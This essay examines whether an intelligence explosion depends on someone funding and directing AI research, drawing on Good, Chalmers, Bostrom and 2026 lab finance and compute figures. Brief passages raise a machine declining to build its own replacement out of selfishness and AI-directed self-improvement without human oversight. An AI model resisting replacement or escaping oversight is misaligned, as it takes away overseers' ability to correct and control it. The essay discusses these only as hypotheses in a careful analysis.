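# Does an Intelligence Explosion Depend on Someone Funding and Pursuing AI Research?

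## What an intelligence explosion is and what AI research consists of

An intelligence explosion is a series of ever faster gains in machine intelligence, caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the best-known argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the debate since then has been about whether a machine could do the design work and whether each round of improvement would make the next one easier. The assumption that somebody pays for the research and chooses to carry it out has had less scrutiny.

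### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than any person at designing machines.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than they are can produce a better machine than that one.
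4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, which can design a better one still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". His text is very compressed, so the third and fourth steps follow the philosopher David Chalmers's reconstruction in *The Singularity* (2010).

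Good moves from the claim that the machine *could* design better machines to the claim that there *would* be an intelligence explosion. Chalmers adds a condition, that the sequence of better machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". A machine that can design better ones will produce none if it has no chips to work with, or if its owners have set it to answering customers' letters. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for whatever keeps such a capacity from being used. The only proviso in Good's famous passage is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he sets no condition about money. Good also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, which may be why he takes the will to build it for granted.

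### Faster progress and accelerating progress

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI doing part or all of the work of building its successors. The term does not necessarily imply an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it even to cases where people still do almost all the work, where AI speeds up progress by some fixed multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

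Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every twelve months. If that rate holds, progress is steady and exponential. If AI tools make researchers twice as productive, so that the doubling time falls to six months and stays there, progress is faster but has sped up only once. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), progress is explosive.

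| Months elapsed | Steady exponential | One-off speed-up | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 16 |

For most of the first two years, the one-off speed-up is ahead of the explosion, so a single measurement of pace cannot tell them apart. METR, an outside evaluation group with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. That doubling fits either column. Telling them apart would require measuring whether the rate keeps rising.

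Ord states the difference in a standard equation. Write Q for capability; then the speed of improvement is

dQ/dt = k·Q^r

where k is a constant and r expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further gains. When r equals 1, doubling Q doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. When r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, by a factor of 2^(1−r), so that the accelerating column in the table corresponds to r = 2. On paper that column reaches infinity at month 24. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since growth of every kind meets some limit and the curve bends into an S. Nor does acceleration have to point towards infinity at a fixed date. If the speed of improvement is proportional to Q·log(Q), growth outruns every exponential and yet stays finite at every moment.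 An explosion in the sense of Good's argument needs only a long stretch of ever faster gains.

Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines think faster without thinking better. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described one in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time, and AI systems take over the work. Each doubling also speeds up the AI systems, so the first takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if everything else needed to make a faster chip, including factories, speeds up along with the designers. AI research also depends on inputs other than the researchers' thinking.

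### The inputs to AI research in 2026

To make a new model, people first come up with ideas about what might work better, such as a change to the network's structure or a different mix of training text. They try these ideas on small models, drop most of them, and test the rest at larger scale. A final training run then produces the model that the company releases. That run has two stages, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The model learns to predict text in pretraining, then uses reinforcement learning to learn skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant.

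All of this uses compute, meaning the calculation that chips perform, counted in operations, and by extension the supply of chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research and development compute budget, which was about $5 billion, on the final runs of released models. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures are in dollars rather than operations. (Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the gap in calculation is probably narrower.) Still, at companies of very different sizes, most of the spending on research compute went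 toward finding out what works. This part is usually called experiment compute.

The chips need buildings and power stations. Electricity is so closely tied to computing capacity that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centres. Few developers own all three. Anthropic is now arranging data centres of its own, but according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In its prospectus for investors, the company warns that its ability to build frontier models, the most capable of the day, "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

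Data also costs money. Early language models learned from raw web text, which was nearly free. Developers now filter and rewrite that text, generate new text with other models, and buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to an Epoch AI essay on software progress.

The newest input is the AI agent, a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing a program, launching an experiment or monitoring a training run. At OpenAI, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every working day of a human researcher, according to *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026). As the article warns, this figure measures running time and doesn't measure discoveries. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run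 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). When an agent takes over a person's task, part of the cost of research moves from wages to chips and electricity, which somebody still has to pay for.

### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers can build a better model in two ways, by using more chips or better methods. Algorithmic efficiency, which modellers write as A, is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. If A doubles, half the compute gives the same result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

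Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute, using methods with an efficiency of 1. A year later, its researchers have found methods that need half the compute for the same result, and it has bought enough chips to train with 300 units. Effective compute is now 300 × 2 = 600, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with 600 units using the old methods. Effective compute would have risen to 300 with the new chips alone and to 200 with the new methods alone.

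Real growth has been faster than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 13.5 each year. The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and the Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50. As an example of efficiency gains, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better on a standard knowledge test than GPT-3 from 2020, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

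Evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend partly on spending. Much of what is called algorithmic efficiency comes from better data, which developers pay for. Some methods also show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would never get the larger gain. How much this matters for an intelligence explosion is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that it counts against one but expects the effect to be small.

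The "software intelligence explosion" of that title is self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone, while the stock of chips stays fixed. This version of the idea seems to need investors least. Once AI systems can do the research, the amount of AI labour is the compute available to run them times their efficiency, or L = C × A in Ord's notation. Each doubling of A lets the same chips do twice as much research, which raises A again. But L still depends on C, so it falls to zero if the power goes off, however efficient the algorithms have become.

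### Three questions in one

Whether an intelligence explosion depends on someone funding and pursuing AI research is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

1. Must somebody pay for a first effort, up to the point where AI can do the research?
2. Does the speed of progress depend on how much money, labour and compute go in?
3. Once AI does the research, must people go on paying for it and deciding that it should continue?

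The answer to the first question is uncontroversially yes. Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, so someone has to build that machine first. Experiments and training runs cost too much for anyone to do that without funding.

Funders' influence over the speed of AI research depends on how much a budget cut would slow it. They have a lot of influence if halving the budget halves the pace, but little if it slows the pace by only a tenth because the best ideas would have received money anyway. The size of the effect is not obvious. For example, at the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse give, freezing the stock of chips would reduce growth in effective compute from 13.5 times a year to 3 times, but only if researchers kept finding better methods just as fast without additional chips to test them on.

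The question about continuation is the most contested. It covers both funding the research, which means supplying chips, power and data, and directing it, which means choosing what to work on and whether to continue. People now do both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems. But a company could hand those decisions to an AI system and keep funding the research. Kaplan's insistence that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight makes sense only if this could happen. An AI system might also earn the money for its own chips, in which case its customers would be funding the research without having chosen to.

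The word "someone" is also ambiguous. AI research needs at least one funder, but that does not mean it needs any particular one. If five companies each have the money and staff to work at the frontier, any one of them could close and the other four could continue the research. The research would still depend on funding, because it would stop if all five closed.

Losing one funder may change when an intelligence explosion happens without changing whether it happens, and it may also change how much the other funders have to pay. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can, in principle, learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the costly experimentation. Their figures support this only weakly. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, as a follower should, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If followers do save money this way, they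 would have to run more of the experiments themselves when a leader stops.

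## From what is physically possible to what gets built

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, estimated its cost from the number of neurons in the human cortex (about ten billion), and judged it "cheap at the price". His route starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and made much better use of money. On this account, the large expense comes early, and the machine itself lowers later costs.

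Good did not discuss who would pay, but he presumably had governments in mind, since he imagined the first two machines in America and Russia and eventually wanted a single machine under United Nations control. He later believed that human survival depended on building the machine early. That would be a reason to pay for it, but people often neglect things they have good reason to pay for. Both 1978 and the end of the century, by which he had thought the machine more likely than not to exist, passed without one. Money may not have been the obstacle, since nobody knew how to build such a machine at any price. But its absence does show that judging a machine to be worth its cost tells us little about when anyone will have one.

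### Chalmers's argument and its condition

Chalmers puts the missing condition into the argument itself. He writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
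3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. For the first premise, he argues that people will be able to simulate a brain and should be able to match what blind evolution achieved. For the second, he argues that whatever method produces AI can probably be improved. The third depends on his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

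Chalmers counts as a defeater only something that keeps a capacity from being used, not everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion. The broader definition would reduce his conclusion to the near-trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. He therefore has to distinguish lacking a capacity from not using it. He says someone has the capacity to do something if they would do it given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances.

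Some obstacles concern the capacity itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, or people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers calls these structural obstacles. He also considers a correlation obstacle, in which machines keep getting better at, say, programming without getting better at anything else people care about, and he counts neither kind of obstacle as a defeater.

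Defeaters matter once the capacity exists. Chalmers calls them situational if circumstances get in the way, as with a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. He calls them motivational if the will is missing or somebody actively prevents the work. People might lose their appetite for the project as it nears completion. The machines might also decline to build successors, a possibility that Good had noticed in 1962. A selfish machine, he wrote, might not wish to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. (Somebody would then have to supply the extra hardware.)

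Chalmers considers unused capacity a more serious obstacle than the structural and correlation problems. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he does not think it obvious that there will be any. A leading defender of the argument therefore thinks its weakest point is whether anyone will carry the work through.

### Lack of money as a defeater

Chalmers argues that foreseeable supplies of energy will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems will probably find ways to exploit more. In his only sentence about money, he adds that something similar applies to financial and other social resources. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, machines that find their own resources are no help with the first premise, because at that stage no such machine exists and people have to pay. Second, the supply of money for AI research, unlike the supply of sunlight,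 depends on someone preferring that use of it to the alternatives.

Lack of money and lack of will are hard to separate. When a backer withdraws from a laboratory, the researchers' circumstances become unfavourable because the backer's motivation has changed. Chalmers's list of ways to prevent AI includes financial means as well as legal and military ones. A motivational defeater, the kind he considers most likely, can therefore take effect through a loss of funding.

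Chalmers also admits, in a footnote, that a resource limit might count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters more when the question is about funding. Suppose that each generation of machine costs three times as much to develop as the one before. We could say that each machine can design its successor but lacks the money, in which case the proportionality thesis still holds and the explosion requires a funder whose budget triples every round. Or we could say that a machine with last round's budget cannot produce a successor, in which case the proportionality thesis is false for machines on a fixed budget. On either description, the explosion fails without a growing budget, so Chalmers's conclusion is conditional on someone pursuing the research with enough resources.

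In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had argued that a defeater was predictable. He suggested that humans are probably living in a simulation whose creators would destroy them before they became a threat, and that otherwise disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy them. Chalmers disputes the reasoning about simulations. On the ordinary catastrophes he says "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and he is still content to conclude that there will be a singularity (his word for an intelligence explosion) if there are no defeaters. He thinks his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

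Chalmers is more confident elsewhere in the reply that the work will go on. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would block further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more intelligent ordinary system would already exist. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but he doubts that it is feasible, and one breakaway group could undo it. He also calls it "probably inevitable" that someone will eventually produce an unconfined AI+ system. His main argument avoids forecasting what people will do, and he supports this forecast only by citing the general progress of technology.

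### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known general reason for that kind of confidence. An essay from his student years, *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), contains an early, related idea. Its "Technology Postulate" is that, if civilisation continues, several items on a list that includes superhuman intelligence and unlimited life span will be technologically feasible within 70 years. The deadline applies only to what people will be able to build. The essay also contains a convergence thesis, that civilisations with different starting points tend towards the same end state, and a track hypothesis, that the future has one or a few paths which a civilisation is unlikely to leave once on them.

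In the same essay, Bostrom grants that some alien civilisations might choose not to colonise space, but if there are billions of them, he finds it "extraordinary" to suppose that not one would ever launch a self-replicating probe. He also offers a reply to this argument. If every advanced civilisation consults a superintelligent machine, and there is a sound reason against colonising, all the machines might find it and all the civilisations might abstain, in effect making a single choice. The argument that AI research will always find a funder faces the same difficulty, because having many funders does little to guarantee funding if the same event would frighten them all.

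The conjecture itself came a decade later, in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will at some point be obtained. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, gives a looser version that covers all technological capabilities the laws of physics allow, not only important and basic ones.

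Bostrom argues that funding affects the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. If nobody prioritizes a technology, people may still reach the capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding will make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but the whole box eventually fills if you keep pouring.

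He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however much effort people make. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. The second possibility is the one that matters for AI, and the image of the sand makes it easy to overlook. Sand slides into an empty corner by its own weight, but law or custom can keep researchers out of a field. Progress in neighbouring fields can reduce the effort that a forbidden technology requires, but somebody still has to make the effort that remains.

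Bostrom does not define what it means for development to "effectively" cease. The most sensible reading of his condition that it does not is that research across a broad front continues and does not dwindle towards nothing. A worldwide ban on AI research alone would then leave the condition satisfied, and the conjecture would imply that the ban eventually fails. Two simpler readings do not work. The first is that development effectively ceases only when all research stops. But if the world did half as much research each year as the year before, research would never stop, yet the total would never exceed twice the first year's amount, and a technology that needed three times that amount would never be developed. The second is that development effectively ceases when effort becomes too small to produce whatever is still missing. Any technology that nobody ever developed would then prove that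 effort had effectively ceased, and the conjecture would be true by definition, which Bostrom denies it is.

The conjecture gives no date, so "eventually" may be a long time. Its reasoning doesn't fix how many technologies are possible or how fast research proceeds. Bostrom asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they would still doubt it over 200 or 10,000 years. A society could therefore ban AI for a century, or lose all private funding for it until 2200, without contradicting him. In 1997, he had also written that someone with high hopes for technology could consistently favour a century-long ban if they thought it the only way to avoid disaster.

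He argues that development would stop for good only if enough people became unwilling to continue it. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to work without tools such as worldwide mind control, which would themselves transform the human condition.

These are demanding requirements, and simple arithmetic seems to support him if the yearly risk of a ban breaking down stays constant. At 1% a year, a ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, as the institutions behind the ban grow stronger, the ban has about a 48% chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom recognises that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might keep technology at a plateau in this way, though he considers it unlikely.

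Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply an intelligence explosion. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. People might learn how to build self-improving machines and then keep them switched off. The conjecture is also about which abilities civilisation will end up with, not how it will get them. People might reach superintelligence through several centuries of steady human work, without accelerating gains.

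Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) lists "speed bumps" that could delay AI and "accelerators" that could bring it forward. The speed bumps include disinclination to pursue AI, societal collapse, an end to the long trend towards cheaper computing, and the exhaustion of the easiest discoveries. The accelerators include better hardware and algorithms, as well as two motives, the savings from replacing human workers and the advantage of having AI first. This is more useful than a bare "absent defeaters" because it includes the reasons to pursue AI as well as the reasons not to. But Muehlhauser and Salamon do not estimate how large each effect is, so we cannot tell from their list whether disinclination would delay AI by five years or five hundred.

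### Whether the premise can be dropped

Some writers go further and argue that the funding will come on its own. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) responds to a list of possible bottlenecks that included economic growth and the availability of investment. He argues that once an AI can do AI research at a human level, it will almost surely attract money, and the investment climate would "quickly become irrelevant". The software industry, finance and the armed forces would all have immediate uses for it, and governments would fear that another country might get there first. Although Japan's economy was stagnant at the time, he has no doubt that Japan would pay to develop a powerful AI that somebody had demonstrated.

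The argument is plausible for the stage it covers, but that stage begins late. Loosemore dates the start of the explosion from when a qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). By then the laboratory exists and somebody has paid for the first such machine. He also assumes that advanced nations with working research sectors still exist, and he concedes that owners affect the pace. If the first machine needed a rare and expensive supercomputer and its owners moved slowly, doubling its intelligence might take five years. With open software and ordinary hardware, it might take two months. Part of that thirtyfold difference comes from the owners' choices.

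Loosemore gives two arguments about the period before such a machine exists. The first is that a "permanent winter" in AI funding is too unstable to believe in, though he admits that he is biased as an AI researcher. He was right that the weak investment of 2011 would not last. The second is that advances in allied fields keep reducing the effort AI requires, so the necessary investment shrinks over time. This is true of a fixed target. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a result that needs $1 billion of compute today will need about $4 million in five years, even if chips get no cheaper. But efficiency improves that fast partly because developers spend so much on improving it. In a long winter the price would fall more slowly, and nobody knows how low it would have to go.

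People who want to drop the premise therefore have to show that the rewards will look large enough to funders before AI can do the research, while the outcome is still uncertain, that funders will not all withdraw together, and that support will last through the whole sequence of machines. Support has to last that long because the words "absent defeaters" apply at every step of Chalmers's argument. He suggests that something like a hundred generations might be needed. If money or will has a 1% chance of running out at each generation, the sequence has a 37% chance of finishing without interruption, the same figure as for the ban that had to last a century.

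They have two good replies to this. The first is that the risk of interruption may depend on how much time passes, not on how many machines are built. If a hundred generations take three years, funders have little time to change their minds. The second is that an interrupted run can start again, so a ban has to hold every year to prevent an explosion, while a single successful run is enough to cause one. This asymmetry is probably the best reason to expect that somebody will carry the research through, but the argument depends on knowledge and equipment surviving the interruption, and on somebody wanting to resume.

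People who insist on the premise also have to argue for their position. Chalmers asks opponents of the intelligence explosion to say exactly where they think it fails, and asks its proponents to argue that no defeater will occur. A sceptic has to describe something that would cut off money or will, show that it is reasonably likely, and explain why it would reach every developer able to continue. Pointing out that funding could stop is not enough, since almost anything could stop. It is hard to show that every developer would be affected. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the American military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. The opinion of seminar participants is weak evidence about what governments will do, but a sceptic has to answer this kind of reasoning.

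How much each side has to prove depends on the claim's deadline. A claim that superintelligence will exist within the next ten thousand years would be false only if research halted permanently worldwide, so leaving out the premise does little harm. Chalmers's prediction of "within centuries" could still come true despite several long collapses in funding. A single four-year collapse would be enough to make a forecast of an intelligence explosion by 2030 wrong, even if research later resumed and succeeded.

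## Who pays for AI research and how the money becomes progress

Any forecast of an intelligence explosion within the next few years relies on today's funders, most of whom are paying for something other than AI research. Advertisers pay Google for attention, businesses pay Anthropic for help with programming, and investors buy shares that they hope to sell for more. Technology companies and AI developers spend part of this money on chips, and use part of the chips' time to look for ways to improve models.

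### The companies that build the data centres

The largest sums come from companies whose main businesses are older than the AI boom. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

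Cloud partners own virtually all of the equipment that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The same money can therefore appear twice in the headlines, once when Microsoft buys a chip and again when OpenAI rents it. Microsoft pays up front and recovers the cost over several years, so it takes a loss if OpenAI stops renting early.

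By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI, so it is not comparable with a yearly budget. Long leases make it harder for a company to withdraw abruptly, because it owes the rent even if it loses confidence in AI.

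The spending has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. They have to cover the difference from savings, loans or share sales. A company that pays for data centres out of advertising profits needs only its own managers' approval, but one that borrows must also convince lenders that they will be repaid.

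Frontier research receives only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably brings the total to less than half. These developers have so far been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can make more chips.

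### How the developers pay their bills

The developers cover their costs with sales and investors' money. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors accept such losses because they expect growth. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion, about 65 times its 2025 revenue.

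Some investors are also suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, a major shareholder. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute, committed a further $25 billion of equity to the company in April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the chip company Broadcom is backing a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic.

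These arrangements are partly circular, since Amazon buys Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends money in Amazon's data centres. The money pays for real chips and buildings, but sales to a customer that the seller finances are weaker evidence of demand than other sales. These arrangements also leave AI research with fewer independent funders than a list of names suggests. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon would lose money both as a shareholder and as a supplier of computing, just when Anthropic most needed help.

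Governments contribute partly through sovereign wealth funds. Anthropic listed Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. The company is now also seeking money from public investors. On 26 October 2026 it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must do before it offers shares on the stock market.

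### The revenue loop

A better model attracts more customers, whose payments help to buy the compute for the next model. This loop has run very fast at Anthropic. According to InterCapital, the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

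Anthropic's compute spending has also grown. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. He estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year.

The loop can pay for itself if customers pay more than it costs to serve them and the surplus covers research on the next model. Anthropic seems to meet the first condition. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that serving customers took less than a third of it. Comparing each company's revenue with all its costs shows how close it is to meeting the second condition.

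| Company and period | Revenue | Costs | Revenue as a share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

The Anthropic figures for 2025 are Epoch AI's reading of projections reported in the press late that year, and they leave out some costs, such as equipment depreciation. Even so, there was a large shift in funding from investors to customers. Investors covered about half of Anthropic's costs in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 customers were covering nearly all of them.

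Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the third, it had an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without that compute, it would have made a profit of about $4.4 billion if sales had stayed the same, though they would probably have been lower because some of the compute may have gone to customers. The loss therefore looks more like the result of a decision to expand than a failure to cover running costs.

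Anthropic has compute commitments of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The contracts presumably stretch over many years, and Anthropic's revenue has multiplied every year. But the company is counting on the loop to continue, and growth was already slower in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

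The loop also depends on what investors expect. In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to slow down together. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that by 14 September investors were weighing what that might cost them. Optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, and had kept valuations very high despite a war with Iran and surging energy prices. If investors have priced in rapid progress, talk of slower progress can make money harder to raise before anyone has slowed down. The effect was not strong enough to deter Anthropic, which registered its share offering six weeks after Amodei's call.

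### How developers divide their compute

Customers pay for research, but serving them takes chips that researchers could also use. A developer that is short of compute has to decide whether to use its next thousand chips to serve paying users or to test ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given research a large share of their compute.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Share for research and training |
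|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most, with under a third for customers |

The first three rows combine several published Epoch AI estimates, and the last comes from Downing. Research's share of OpenAI's spending fell in 2025 as its products spread, but total spending more than doubled, so research spending still rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion. More customers can therefore mean that research gets a smaller share of the chips but more chips overall.

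Denain and Wu divide research spending into final training runs and everything else. Anthropic published a different breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

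Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to research led by AI systems. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the same document, describes it as safety work's share of AI-led research. Either way, about 94% of the compute for AI research went to work other than safety. The figures cover only one week, so a single large training run could change the proportions, and Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down.

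*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published these metrics because compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify. Outsiders can count chips and measure electricity, but they have no comparable way to count good ideas. Compute spending is therefore the part of AI research that a government or an investor can most easily monitor and cut.

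### The research production function

How much progress a given budget buys depends on how research works. Economists describe this with a research production function, an equation that gives the rate of new results from the effort put in. The version most used for AI comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth in the 1990s:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
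- L is research labour, meaning the amount of work that researchers do.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) expresses how well extra labour adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

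To see the effect of β, suppose a team of fixed size doubles efficiency in its first year, from 1 to 2. If β is 0, efficiency keeps doubling every year, reaching 4 after two years and 8 after three. If β is 1, the term in A drops out and the team adds the same amount each year. Efficiency then goes from 2 to 3 to 4, and the yearly gain falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. If β is greater than 1, the amount added each year also shrinks.

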